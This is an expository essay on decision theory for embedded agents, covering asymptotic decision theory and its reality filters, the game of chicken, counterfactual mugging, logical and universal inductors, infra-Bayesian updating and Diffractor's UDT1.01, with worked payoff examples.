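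A defender of substitution can reply that the history is irrelevant when payoffs depend only on actions, so the agent may leave its own workings out of its model. According to *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, the theory's original version required embedders to be continuous, which roughly means that if agents' actions converge, their payoffs must too. Together with the theory's other conditions, this requirement ruled out most definable games, including simple ones such as predicting a sequence of bits.

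Alternatively, the agent could ask what it would have had to be like to act otherwise. Schwarz wonders why an FDT agent doesn't just suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem". Such agents are possible, even if they don't follow FDT, so the supposition involves no mathematical falsehood. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* similarly proposes finding a function f′ that resembles f but really does return b, and substituting it for f in every linked process, rather than forcing f to return b.

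Considering other possible agents requires forgetting something about the actual one. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, an agent that sees the million is certain to take only one box, so there is no consistent world in which it takes both. If it forgets its choice and what it sees, two consistent histories remain. Agents that take one box see the million and get it, while agents that take both see an empty box and get $1,000. Likewise, in the five-and-ten problem, the agent can forget that it maximises utility and remember only that it takes the 5 with some probability. It can then compare the options without exploring.

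Forgetting too much causes a different problem. Suppose an agent is offered a choice of $1,000 or $2,000 after taking one box, or a choice of $0 or $10 million after taking both. If the agent has forgotten that it maximises utility, it doesn't know what it would choose later, so neither first move has a definite value. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* suggests comparing policies that cover all the choices, but it doesn't say how similar f′ has to be to f.

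Another proposal, policy-dependent source code, lets the agent's code vary with its policy. Suppose an agent reads its own code, A, and then goes left. Code A could not have made it go right. But an agent that went right would have had some other code, B, and would have read B instead, so it is consistent to suppose that the agent went right. This supposition also implies that the programmers wrote different code, which would have required some chance event or the initial state of the universe to be different.

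Critics of this proposal worry about how different such worlds might be from the actual one. Suppose going left has yielded 10 every time, going right yields 5, and the agent has learned to go left. An agent that still goes right after that experience might come from a world where going right usually yields 100. If the first agent values going right by what happens in that world, it will go right and get 5.

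The proposal's defender replied that imagining a maximiser going right is even stranger, since an agent that does so is more likely to want something else or not to be a maximiser at all. That may be true, but the agent's origin doesn't affect the reward for going right. An agent that relies on the defender's point makes the same kind of mistake as one that gives up smoking because smokers tend to have the lesion. The defender accepts that the two problems are similar and that the approach resembles evidential decision theory. Substituting an action with no history avoids the mistake, but only by leaving out everything else that the history might affect.

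### Knowledge that the problem description supplies

Diffractor's complaint that UDT1.1 is given its data in the problem description applies to any embedding. The agent is optimal given facts that an agent in the world would first have to find out, such as whether the other player runs the same program, or whether a predictor bases its predictions on choices or on eye colour.

An updateless agent can't avoid the problem by starting with probabilities over every possible embedding, because those probabilities would have to favour the embeddings it is likely to face, which already requires knowledge about the world. Otherwise, the agent can't learn anything about new cases from the ones it has experienced. For example, if each of the 1,048,576 strings of twenty binary digits either has or lacks a certain property, and every pattern of answers is equally likely, then learning the answers for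 a million strings gives no information about the remaining 48,576.

A learner can do better only if it can rule out most patterns in advance. For embeddings, the class of possible environments must be narrow enough that the agent can learn, from a manageable amount of experience, which predictors exist, how well they can predict it, and which commitments are worth making.

Experiments can supply some of this knowledge. MacDermott and colleagues describe a trial that randomly assigns decision rules, instead of single actions, to a group of agents. If a predictor examines each agent after the assignment, her predictions will follow the assigned rules if she models decisions, but not if she goes by eye colour. In Newcomb's problem, the first result would give an FDT agent the arrow it needs from rule to prediction, because it would show that the prediction is an ordinary effect of the rule.

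The same trial doesn't settle which embedding is correct for the game against a copy. If an experimenter gives one twin a new rule after the copying, the other twin stays the same, as the own-place embedding predicts. If she changes the program before the copying, both twins change, as the both-places embedding predicts. The results don't show which of these interventions resembles a decision by one of the twins.

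The agent also has to get the form of the embedding right. In the earlier problem with the red and blue rooms, an agent wins $100 if it would press different buttons in the two rooms. Suppose it always presses A in the red room and B in the blue one. In its record, both buttons have always paid $100. An embedding that takes only the button as input fits this record perfectly, but gives the agent no reason not to press A in both rooms, which would win it nothing.

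## Learning which embedding is true

An agent that doesn't know which embedding is correct can keep a list of candidates and compare their predictions with its actual results. Asymptotic decision theory (ADT), which dates from late 2016, does this with a logical inductor. The agent stops relying on candidates whose predictions are wrong.

### The algorithm

In the form that *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* gives, ADT has four inputs:

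- a finite list of embeddings
- a finite list of strategies the agent can copy, such as "always take one box"
- a logical inductor that learns soon after each round what utility the agent received
- a sequence of tolerances δ₁, δ₂, … that shrinks to zero

For an embedding E, the maximiser m(E) copies the listed strategy with the highest expected score in E under the inductor. Uₜ is the utility the agent actually gets in round t. In that round, ADT does the following.

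1. It puts itself into each embedding and asks what the inductor expects the result to be. The embedding passes if this is close to the utility the inductor expects in reality, so that |𝔼ₜ(Eₜ(ADTₜ)) − 𝔼ₜ(Uₜ)| < δₜ. This test is the "reality filter".
2. For each embedding that passes, it looks up the embedding's promise, 𝔼ₜ(Eₜ(m(E))), which is the score the maximiser expects in that embedding.
3. It picks the embedding with the highest promise and does what that embedding's maximiser does.

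Suppose that going left really pays 0.3 and going right pays 0.6, and the agent has three embeddings on its list.

| Embedding | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| True | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Too pessimistic | 0.3 | 0 |
| Too optimistic | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The optimistic embedding predicts 0.9, so the agent uses it, goes left and gets 0.3. The embedding then fails the filter, so the agent switches to the true embedding and goes right. The optimistic embedding is correct about going right, so it starts to pass again. If the agent uses it with probability p, its prediction for the agent is too high by 0.6p, and it passes only while 0.6p is below the tolerance δₜ. The agent therefore keeps returning to the optimistic embedding, but less and less often as δₜ shrinks. It never uses the pessimistic embedding, which predicts only 0.3.

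The true embedding should pass the filter in the long run. If the inductor kept pricing "what the true embedding returns for this agent" above "what this agent gets", a trader could sell the first and buy the second. Chance differences would average out over many rounds, and the trader would make money without limit. The same argument works in reverse, so the two prices converge, but the argument doesn't show that they converge faster than the tolerance shrinks.

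### Optimism in place of exploration

ADT can learn an action's value without taking the action at random. In the five-and-ten problem, a wealthy trader could hold down the price of taking 10 because its bets were void whenever the agent took 5. But a bet on what an embedding returns for 10 is eventually settled, whichever action the agent takes, because the embedding is a function that a computer can evaluate or approximate for any input. A trader who bets on a false value therefore loses money.

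The agent still has to find out whether the embedding describes the world. It does this by considering the embeddings it hasn't ruled out and acting on the one that predicts the best outcome. If the true embedding is among these and predicts 1 for taking 10, a false one that predicts 0.5 for taking 5 can't keep the agent from trying the 10.

This also helps in Agent Simulates Predictor, where exploring agents take both boxes because, as *An environment for studying counterfactuals* notes, the predictor can't tell when they explore. The both-places embedding substitutes a strategy for both the agent's choice and the choice the predictor is predicting. In this embedding, "always take one box" earns $1,000,000 and "always take both" earns $1,000, so the maximiser learns to copy the first. If ADT learns to use this embedding, it takes one box. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* gives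 a 90% probability that ADT also does well in XOR blackmail and in Parfit's hitchhiker, where a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if she predicts that he will pay her afterwards.

The "if" matters because the list may also contain the own-place embedding, which changes the agent's action and leaves the prediction alone. Let p be the probability that the agent takes one box, so that the opaque box holds $1,000,000 × p. Taking both boxes would pay $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 under the own-place embedding, and taking one would pay $1,000,000 under the both-places embedding. Both embeddings pass the filter, since they agree on what the agent itself gets. If p is above 0.999, the own-place figure is higher, so the agent takes both boxes and p falls. If p is below 0.999, the agent takes one box and p rises. So p would settle at 0.999 and the agent would average $999,001 a round, which means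 the own-place embedding costs it only about $1,000 a round.

According to *Where does ADT Go Wrong?*, ADT's counterfactual is well defined "at the cost of a poor fit to reality", and ADT gets the million because of that poor fit. When ADT considers copying another agent's strategy, it expects to get what that agent would get. The predictor would leave the box empty for an agent that always takes both boxes, so ADT expects to do badly by copying that agent. LIEDT instead estimates what LIEDT itself would get by taking both boxes on this occasion, and correctly finds that it would get $1,000 more.

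### The dominance theorem and the matching game

The original 2016 paper on ADT claimed more than good behaviour on particular problems. It had a theorem that the maximiser for an embedding does at least as well in that embedding as every strategy on its list. To state this for repeated problems, say that agent A dominates agent B on an embedding E if

lim sup (1/t) × Σ [Eᵢ(B) − Eᵢ(A)] ≤ 0 as t → ∞

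where the sum runs over rounds 1 to t. In words, B's average advantage over A is at most zero in the long run. The theorem is false, and the matching game described earlier, in which the opponent uses the agent's own probabilities, is a counterexample. If the agent goes left with probability x, its expected payoff is

x² + (1 − x)²

which is 1 when x is 0 or 1 and 0.5 when x is one half.

The maximiser in the 2016 paper returns probabilities instead of a single move. It uses a smoothed version of "pick the best" that divides probability among strategies of nearly equal value. The proof sorts the strategies into classes whose members have the same value in the limit, and correctly shows that the maximiser ends up choosing within the best class. But its conclusion that the maximiser's behaviour converges to that of any one member doesn't follow. For example, "always left" and "always right"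 are both in the best class but never make the same move. The maximiser mixes them evenly and earns 0.5 less per round than either.

One of ADT's inventors, commenting on the later write-up, accepted that this was an error in the proof but objected to the write-up's other counterexample, the Evil problem. The 2016 theorem is about the limit of the maximiser's behaviour as the smoothing goes to zero, and a program may be unable to compute that limit. If so, nobody can build the environment that the Evil problem requires, which contains a model of that behaviour. The write-up's author agreed that the Evil problem affects only the later version, in which the maximiser returns one action. That action may be to consult a random number generator in the environment, and the author preferred this version because it doesn't assume that an agent can randomise perfectly by itself.

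The later write-up also drops the 2016 continuity condition, which required agents that act almost alike to get almost the same payoff. The matching game satisfies this condition because x² + (1 − x)² changes smoothly with x, so restoring the condition wouldn't make the theorem true.

### Does ADT crash into itself?

Suppose an agent playing chicken gets 1 if it goes straight while the other driver swerves, 0.8 if it swerves, and 0 if they crash. For some time after 2016, researchers set ADT aside because they thought that two identical ADT agents playing this game would both go straight and crash every round.

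The argument in *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* uses a third embedding, called the Spoofer. It replaces the agent with the chosen strategy and makes the opponent an ADT agent that knows which strategy it faces. An opponent that knows it faces "always go straight" learns to swerve, so the Spoofer predicts a payoff of 1 for the agent. If the agent puts itself into the Spoofer, the result is one ADT agent playing another, which is the real situation. The Spoofer therefore seems to pass the reality filter with the highest predicted payoff on the list. Each agent then acts as if it moved first and the other had to give way.

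*Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* answers that this treats two opponents as one. The Spoofer's opponent considers only the embedding in which it faces the substituted strategy, while the real opponent, like the agent, chooses among all three. If the agent settled on going straight, it would crash and get 0 every round while the Spoofer kept predicting 1. The Spoofer would then fail the filter, and under the other two embeddings, the agent's best choice would be to swerve.

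The commenter who had helped invent ADT replied that the answer depends on whether an embedding takes an action or a whole agent as its input. If it takes an action, then "straight" and an ADT agent that always goes straight are the same input and must get the same value. If it takes an agent, it can return 1 for a simple program that always goes straight and 0 for an ADT agent that does the same. A Spoofer of this second kind passes the filter in every round because it predicts the ADT agent correctly. The two eventually agreed that the 2016 continuity condition excludes this Spoofer. The crash is possible without that condition, but requiring it puts chicken outside the problems that the 2016 proof was meant to cover.

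### Two promises of 0.81

The later write-up replaced the failed theorem with a conjecture that if every embedding on the list is regret-free, ADT dominates m(E) on every listed embedding E that keeps passing the filter. Regret-free means, roughly, that a maximiser doesn't expect to gain by optimising for another embedding.

One attempted proof builds a trader that profits whenever ADT prefers a rival embedding F to the true one, T. Suppose F's promise exceeds T's by at least ε, again and again. Each time, the trader makes four trades:

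- It sells a share in "what m(F) gets in F" and buys one in "what m(F) gets in T". Since T is regret-free, m(F) does no better in T than m(T) does, so the trader collects at least about ε.
- It buys a share in "what ADT gets in F" and sells one in "what ADT gets in T". Both embeddings pass the filter, so these two prices are almost equal.

ADT then uses F, so it does what m(F) does. The shares now cancel and the trader keeps ε. A trader can't keep profiting this way against a logical inductor, so a rival can't stay clearly in the lead.

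The proof fails when several embeddings look about equally good. The trader can't tell which one ADT will use, so it has to buy and sell conditional contracts. Adding the condition "given that ADT uses F" may then change the price of "what m(F) gets in F".

Chicken shows how large that change can be. Drop the Spoofer and keep the both-places and own-place embeddings. The agent can swerve, go straight, or consult a random number generator and swerve 90% of the time. In the both-places embedding, if both drivers randomise independently, the third strategy is worth

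0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81

which is slightly better than the 0.8 for always swerving. Going straight is worth 0 because both drivers do it.

ADT can't settle on either embedding. If it settled on the both-places embedding, its opponent would swerve 90% of the time, the own-place embedding would give an expected payoff of 0.9 for going straight, and the agent would switch. If it settled on the own-place embedding, going straight would look better when the opponent swerves more than 80% of the time, and swerving would look better when the opponent swerves less, so the identical players would end up swerving 80% of the time. The own-place embedding would then give an expected payoff of 0.8, and the agent would switch to the both-places embedding, which gives 0.81.

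So the agent switches unpredictably between the two embeddings until they predict equal payoffs. This happens when it uses the both-places embedding 90% of the time and the own-place one 10%. It then swerves in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of rounds.

| Strategy | Value in the both-places embedding | Value in the own-place embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Go straight | 0 | 0.81 |
| Swerve 90% of the time | 0.81 | 0.801 |

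Each embedding promises 0.81, but the agent gets less. Its opponent is the same program, so both players use the same embedding in any given round. When they use the own-place embedding, they both go straight and crash. The agent averages

0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.729

and would have done better by always swerving. The filter doesn't detect the problem, because each embedding predicts exactly 0.729 when the agent puts itself in.

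The author was only moderately sure that this was the one stable outcome, and in September 2018 couldn't show that the own-place embedding was regret-free, so the conjecture stayed open. A month later, the same author's *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* concluded that the game of chicken refutes the conjecture.

### A stricter filter

An early repair made the reality filter compare predictions case by case instead of on average. For each embedding F that the agent might use, the new filter compares what E predicts the agent will get with what the agent really gets, both conditional on the agent using F. It multiplies each gap by the probability that the agent uses F, then adds the results. A conditional expectation can be nonsense when its condition is almost certainly false, but the filter then gives that gap almost no weight.

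This excludes some misleading embeddings but not the one in chicken. The own-place embedding is right about the agent in every case, including the crashes, and is wrong only in the value it assigns to going straight. Before the agent has settled on an embedding, "go straight" has a value of 0.81 because the opponent will probably swerve. Given that the agent uses the own-place embedding, however, the opponent uses it too, and the value is 0. This is the same gap between a counterfactual and a conditional expectation that makes Demski's Dutch book possible.

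*When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* therefore adds a second filter. An embedding E passes if

P(ADT uses E) × |𝔼(E(m(E))) − 𝔼(E(ADT) | ADT uses E)| < δ

The first expectation is E's promise, and the second is what E predicts for the agent when the agent acts on that promise. At the outcome above, the own-place embedding scores 0.1 × |0.81 − 0| = 0.081, so it fails once δ is below 0.081. The both-places embedding scores 0.9 × |0.81 − 0.81| = 0 and passes. The own-place embedding passes again if the agent almost never uses it, so the agent still crashes occasionally, but the share of rounds with a crash shrinks with δ and the agent's average payoff approaches 0.81.

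*Where does ADT Go Wrong?* had pointed in this direction a year earlier. It traced the problem to the reality filter, which tests the agent as a whole when it should test the policy the agent ends up choosing. A commenter there proposed requiring three numbers to agree: what the embedding predicts for the chosen policy, what it predicts for the agent, and what the agent actually expects to get. The commenter considered this necessary for reasonable counterfactuals but not obviously sufficient.

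With both filters in place, a version of the conjecture becomes a theorem.

**Suppose an embedding E on the finite list passes both filters in the limit, and the inductor's expectations for the agent's utility and for m(E)'s score in E are each accurate on average over time. Then in the long run the agent's average utility is at least m(E)'s average score in E.**

The proof runs as follows.

1. If an embedding clearly fails a filter, ADT gives it a value of zero and doesn't use it. A trader could profit by betting against its use, so the inductor gives that use almost no probability. Nearly all the probability is on embeddings that pass both filters.
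2. Take an embedding F that the agent uses with more than negligible probability. By the second filter, F's promise is close to what F predicts for the agent when the agent uses F. By the reality filter, that is close to what the agent really gets when it uses F.
3. The agent uses F only if F's promise is at least about as high as E's.
4. So the agent expects to get at least about E's promise, whichever embedding it uses. The two accuracy assumptions turn this into a statement about actual averages.

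The first accuracy assumption is fairly mild because the inductor sees the agent's utility after every round. The author expects it to hold without being assumed if each trader also receives the worst-case value of its own holdings. The second assumption is stronger, since the inductor may get very little feedback about how m(E) would have scored, and its errors could cluster in long runs.

The theorem also applies only if some embedding passes the second filter. An embedding can describe reality perfectly and still fail it, as the own-place embedding does in chicken. In the toy problems the author knew of, there always seemed to be an equally accurate embedding that passed, in which the agent's action influences its opponent.

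### What the stricter filter costs

The second filter doesn't always select the embedding that earns the agent more. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the first version of ADT took one box in 99.9% of rounds. With utility measured in millions of dollars, the both-places embedding predicts a payoff of 1. When the agent uses it, the opaque box holds only 0.999, because the predictor allows for the one round in a thousand in which the agent takes both boxes. The gap is 0.001, so the embedding fails once the tolerance drops below about that level. The own-place embedding has no gap, because taking both boxes always pays exactly what that embedding predicts.

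The agent now uses the own-place embedding more often, and the predictor puts less in the box. This widens the gap for the both-places embedding, which passes again only when the agent hardly ever uses it. In the long run the agent takes both boxes in nearly every round and gets about $1,000. The theorem still holds, because the own-place embedding is the one that passes in the limit, and its maximiser does no better.

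So the filter that stops the agent from crashing in chicken also stops it from getting the million. *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* considers whether any fix would have this effect, and suspects that a better filter might turn ADT into something like LIEDT. A simple argument supports this suspicion. Let L be an embedding that returns, for each action, the utility the inductor expects given that action. L passes both filters because the utility it returns is a conditional expectation by definition. Any other embedding that the agent regularly uses must agree with L about the action it recommends, or it fails a filter. It therefore can't return a higher utility for that action than L does, so an agent with L on its list can do little better than follow L, which is what LIEDT does.

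A commenter on the proof raised this objection and knew of no problem in which the filtered ADT outperforms LIEDT. The argument doesn't cover actions the agent almost never takes, for which L may hold a spurious counterfactual. The filters hardly apply to an unused embedding, so a rival embedding that predicts a better outcome still gets tried. ADT's remaining advantage is therefore mainly that it can do without random exploration.

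### Longer lists

All of this assumes a finite list. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* gives an example in which optimistic choice fails very badly on an infinite one. The agent gets an electric shock every time it presses a button. The list contains an embedding in which every press gives a reward of 1, another in which the first press gives a shock and every later press gives a reward of 1, another in which the first two presses give shocks, and so on. Each shock refutes one embedding, but in the next one on the list the following press gives the reward. The agent therefore presses the button forever, even though the correct embedding, in which every press gives a shock, is also on the list.

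A commenter suggested subtracting a penalty from the promise of more complex embeddings, an idea borrowed from algorithms for gambling problems with infinitely many options. Suppose leaving the button alone is worth 0.5, and the penalty is 0.1 for each binary digit needed to write down the number of shocks. The promise of "32 shocks, then 1 forever" is then 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the agent gives up after at most 32 shocks. With a penalty of 0.01 per digit, it would accept about 2⁵⁰ shocks, roughly a million billion. But if a penalty of 0.1 per digit applied to every embedding's description, the agent would never try a true embedding that took ten digits to describe, even if its promise of 1 was correct.

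The theorem about the two filters doesn't extend easily to a list that grows over time either, and *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* describes four obstacles. The proof splits an expectation into one term for each embedding, and the inductor's guarantees cover such sums only when their total size stays bounded. The profit from betting against a failing embedding shrinks as the list grows, so a trader's total profit might stay bounded. The small errors that the filters tolerate also add up across the list. If the agent adds one embedding per round, the tolerance has to shrink faster than 1/t to keep the total error small.

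The fourth obstacle, which the author considers the largest, is that a tolerance that shrinks too quickly can exclude the true embedding. The inductor's two expectations for the true embedding seem to converge, but nobody has shown how quickly, and the author acknowledges that the rate might be too slow for any program to compute. In that case, an agent that added candidates on a fixed schedule could reject the correct one for being slightly inaccurate.

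## When the agent's history is a disadvantage

An agent that has learned the correct embedding can still lose by acting on everything it knows. Some environments reward an agent for what it would have done if its observations had been different. Once the agent has seen what actually happened, it can no longer get that reward, so it has no reason to act in the way that earns it.

### Counterfactual mugging

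According to *Timeline of decision theory*, Vladimir Nesov introduced the standard example, counterfactual mugging, in March 2009. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for $10. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $100 only if she predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. She explains all this to the agent, then shows it that the coin landed tails.

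The agent's policy only has to settle what it does on tails. As a function of that policy, the problem is

E(pay) = 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45

E(refuse) = $0

An agent that maximises this embedding pays. An agent that first takes the coin's result into account compares losing $10 with losing nothing, and refuses. The second agent is right that the coin landed tails and that paying will bring it nothing.

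In Newcomb's problem, conditioning on the action was enough to get the million, because taking one box was evidence that the box on the table was full. Paying the $10 is evidence only about what would have happened if the coin had landed heads. The researcher Vanessa Kosoy pointed out on the podcast AXRP in 2021 that evidential and causal agents therefore both refuse to pay. In Kosoy's version, an agent that would pay $100 if the coin landed one way gets a million dollars if it lands the other way, so an agent that would refuse makes $499,950 less on average. Either agent would commit to paying if it could do so before the toss, but neither theory lets it act afterward as though it had.

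MacDermott and colleagues find that an agent needs two changes to act as it would have committed to act. It has to choose its decision rule instead of its act, and it has to stop conditioning on what it has observed. In this problem, an agent that makes only one of these changes still refuses to pay. If it compares rules but takes tails as given, the rule of paying costs $10 and earns nothing. If it ignores how the coin landed but intervenes only on the physical act of handing over money, the prediction stays the same, and paying costs $5 on average.

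Demski and Garrabrant describe a card game with the same structure. Alice draws a card that is either high or low, and she may show it. Another player then states a probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she thinks only about the card in her hand, she shows a low card, because she then loses nothing. But this means that not showing a card reveals that it is high, and she loses $1. On average, she loses 50 cents. If she never shows her card, the other player can only say one half, and she loses 25 cents.

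### A bit the agent would do better not to know

The second obstacle in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* is a counterfactual mugging for agents that learn. On day n there is a random bit bₙ, equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent knows the bit. The predictor has a far more powerful logical inductor, Qₙ, but won't learn the bit until much later. Meanwhile she can work out exactly what the agent would do if it were told either value. The agent again takes 5 or 10, and its utility is

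Uₙ = (Aₙ + bₙ × 100 × Qₙ(Aₙ = 5 | bₙ = 0)) / 1000

When the bit is 1, the agent gets a large reward if the predictor expects that the agent would have taken 5 had the bit been 0. The agent has four possible policies.

| Action if b = 0 | Action if b = 1 | Utility if b = 0 | Utility if b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0.005 | 0.110 | 0.0575 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.055 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
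| 10 | 5 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.0075 |

A learning agent settles on the policy in the third row. On days when the bit is 0, its utility doesn't depend on the prediction, and taking 10 earns 0.005 more than taking 5. On days when the bit is 1, the prediction is about something the agent is not doing, so taking 10 again earns 0.005 more. The agent ends up with about 0.010 a day, less than a fifth of what the best policy earns.

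This predictor can foresee exploratory moves, so the agent's loss doesn't come from unpredictable exploration, unlike in the earlier Newcomb-like problem. If the agent didn't know the bit either, it would find that exploring by taking 5 yielded 0.055 on average and by taking 10 yielded 0.010, and it would learn to take 5. It loses 0.045 a day by knowing the bit. When the bit is 0 and the agent explores by taking 5, the benefit goes to a version of that day on which the bit is 1. That version never happens, so the benefit never appears in the agent's history.

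Garrabrant grants that the problem looks contrived but thinks it comes up constantly. Someone with no secret may still decline to answer questions, even though this hurts her socially, because if she declined only when she had a secret, declining would reveal that she had one. Poker players face the same choice with every hand.

The obstacle can also give an agent a reason to replace its own decision rule. Before it learns the bit, the agent can foresee that it will take 10 either way. It would rather commit to taking 5, which would raise its expected utility from 0.010 to 0.055.

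### No prior over mathematics to return to

A Bayesian agent can solve Garrabrant's problem by setting aside what it has learned. Its prior gives each value of the bit probability one half, and it can use that prior to choose a function from bits to actions. It then looks up the bit and takes the action the function assigns to it. The prior remains available because the agent's current beliefs are that prior conditioned on its observations.

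A logical inductor's beliefs are prices, and today's prices are not yesterday's prices conditioned on a list of new facts. Prices change when the theorem prover proves something, but also when traders gain or lose money and when new traders enter. One can still look up what the inductor believed on an earlier day, but those beliefs are cruder about everything, including the consequences of each policy.

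Garrabrant hoped to supply the missing prior with the objects that *Universal Inductors* defines. A universal inductor is a computable sequence of probability distributions over infinite strings of 0s and 1s, which is also a logical inductor for a theorem prover that never proves anything. It differs from the usual kind of logical inductor in two ways that looked useful:

- Its beliefs form a genuine probability distribution at every stage, where an ordinary inductor's need do so only in the limit.
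- It takes in mathematics only by conditioning. One matches each place in the string with a sentence and conditions on the theorems proved so far. Conditioning on the theorems of Peano arithmetic gives a logical inductor for arithmetic, and conditioning on those of set theory gives one for set theory.

The unconditioned distribution seemed to be what an updateless agent needed, a state of belief from before it had learned any mathematics.

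This distribution is a problem because it already contains a great deal of mathematics. Suppose the predictor replaces her coin with a distant digit of π. The digits of π have a much shorter description than a string that follows π for a long way and then departs from it. A powerful universal inductor that has seen the opening digits therefore expects the true ones to continue, even if nobody has conditioned it on the axioms of arithmetic. If it is 99% sure that the digit is one on which the agent must pay, then paying is worth 0.01 × $100 − 0.99 × $10 = −$8.90, and the agent refuses. Before working out the digit, the agent should have valued paying at $45.

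Garrabrant thought the problem was that universal inductors represent uncertainty about which mathematical theory one is in, when the agent needs uncertainty about how its calculations will come out. A critic replied that no inductor can predict a digit too distant for it to compute. That is true, and a weak enough stage of the inductor would still give even odds on the digit. But such a stage would also predict everything else poorly. The policy-selection method ran into the same difficulty when it had to decide how long to run its inductor before choosing a policy.

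### An update that keeps the other branches in the sum

Kosoy and Alex Appel took a different approach in infra-Bayesianism, where the agent does update, but in a way that preserves its original plan. The framework is for agents in a world too complicated for any of their hypotheses to describe fully. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. It might specify that every second bit of a sequence is 0 and leave the other bits unconstrained. The agent assigns no probabilities to the distributions in the set. It judges each policy by its lowest expected utility under any of them and chooses the policy for which this minimum is highest.

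Such a set can include a predictor without assuming that she responds to the agent's policy. The agent's model lets her make any prediction, but assigns infinite utility if the prediction turns out false. Nothing in the agent's record can contradict this absurd-sounding rule, because a reliable predictor never makes a false prediction. An agent that plans for the worst case can then ignore false predictions. In a later version, Kosoy and Appel replaced the infinite reward with a statement that a false prediction is impossible, so that no distribution over what follows one remains in the set.

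In counterfactual mugging, the set has two members, one for each prediction. Before the toss, the policies compare as follows.

| Policy | She predicts "pay" | She predicts "refuse" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | $45 | Infinite | $45 |
| Refuse on tails | Infinite | $0 | $0 |

So the agent plans to pay. If it then sees tails and conditions each member of the set on that observation, the expected value of paying falls from $45 to −$10 while the value of refusing stays at $0, so the agent refuses.

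Two extra numbers prevent this. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write each member of the set as a probability distribution μ with a weight λ and an offset c. It gives a utility function f the value

λ × E_μ(f) + c

When the agent observes an event L, the member changes from (λμ, c) to

(λμL, c + λμ((1 − L)f))

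Here μL is the part of the distribution in which L occurs, and μ((1 − L)f) is the expected utility from the part in which it doesn't. The agent thus keeps its original probability of reaching its present situation and the utility it expected from all other situations.

Take the member in which the predictor expects payment. It starts with a weight of 1 and an offset of $0. After tails, the agent has reached a branch that had probability 0.5, and the heads branch contributes 0.5 × $100 = $50 to the offset. Paying is now worth

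0.5 × (−$10) + $50 = $45

as it was before the toss. In the other member the offset is $0, and refusing is still worth $0. Every entry in the table is unchanged, and so the agent pays.

The same thing happens in general, because the update only splits an expectation into a part for the branch the agent is in and a part for the rest. If the agent keeps both parts, the total for each policy stays the same, and so does the worst case. A final step rescales the values, but it rescales every member of the set in the same way, so their order doesn't change. To compute the offset, the agent has to know how it would have acted in the branches it didn't reach, but not what it will do from here on.

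The method has a limit, which Kosoy calls pseudo-causality, in that a choice can't affect the outcome through a situation that has probability zero. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, suppose the predictor expects the agent to take both boxes on seeing a full one, and so leaves the box empty. The agent never sees a full box, so it can't prove her wrong, and this pessimistic possibility stays in the set whatever the agent's policy is. Planning to take one box therefore doesn't improve the worst case. The method works if her decision depends instead on what the agent would do on seeing an *empty* box. She can't show an empty box to an agent that would then take only that box, because that would falsify her prediction.

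Aryal and colleagues built the first working agent of this kind. In a Newcomb's problem with $1 in the clear box and up to $10 in the opaque one, it takes only the opaque box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 55%, which is the best policy. This result shows little about learning, however, because the agent's model already contained the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing left to learn. They leave multi-step decisions to future work.

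Their other experiments show how much reward an agent can lose by planning for the worst case. The agents repeatedly chose between two options, and in "risky" worlds the option that usually gave the higher reward sometimes lost 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that assumed only 1% were fell short of the best policy's total reward by a median of 609.6, compared with 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. When only 1% were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent fell short by 39.6, and a Bayesian agent with the right prior by 0.4.

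### Choosing which earlier self to consult

The infra-Bayesian agent agrees with its earlier self about everything. In *UDT1.01*, Diffractor looks for an agent that follows its earlier self on some matters and its own judgement on others. The proposal sorts the effects of a decision into three groups:

- Causal effects are the ordinary ones on the agent's future.
- Retrocausal effects are those on the agent's past, by way of something that predicted the decision, as in Parfit's hitchhiker.
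- Cross-branch effects are those on situations the agent is not in, such as the $100 on heads.

For each effect, the agent uses the beliefs of the latest version of itself that could still commit and had not yet seen the outcome. For causal effects, that is the present self. For retrocausal effects, it is the past self whose situation the decision influences. For cross-branch effects, it is the last self that didn't know which branch it would be in.

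Diffractor reaches this rule by eliminating the other candidates. A self in another branch could never have bound the agent, and if the branches differ over a digit of π, there may be no fact about what that self would believe. The agent doesn't yet have its future self's beliefs. A more recent past self already knows how the coin landed and sees no point in caring about heads. A more distant one would have preferred to leave the commitment to a better-informed later self.

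In counterfactual mugging, the agent values the $100 as it would have just before the toss, at 0.5 × $100 = $50. It uses the same odds for the cost of paying, but judges that cost by what it knows now. The cost is 0.5 × $10 = $5, so it pays. Now suppose it has learned since the toss that the $10 is its fare home, and that being stranded would be as bad as losing $200. The cost becomes 0.5 × $200 = $100, which exceeds the $50 that gave its earlier self reason to promise payment, so the agent keeps its money. An agent that had fixed its policy before the toss without foreseeing this would have paid.

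An agent of this kind has to distinguish two sorts of information. A plannable observation is an input to its policy, such as the result of the toss. An unplanned observation is anything else that affects its choice, and most of these come from thinking. They include its estimate of what an action is worth, its guess about how it usually behaves, and its view of how much its choices influence a predictor.

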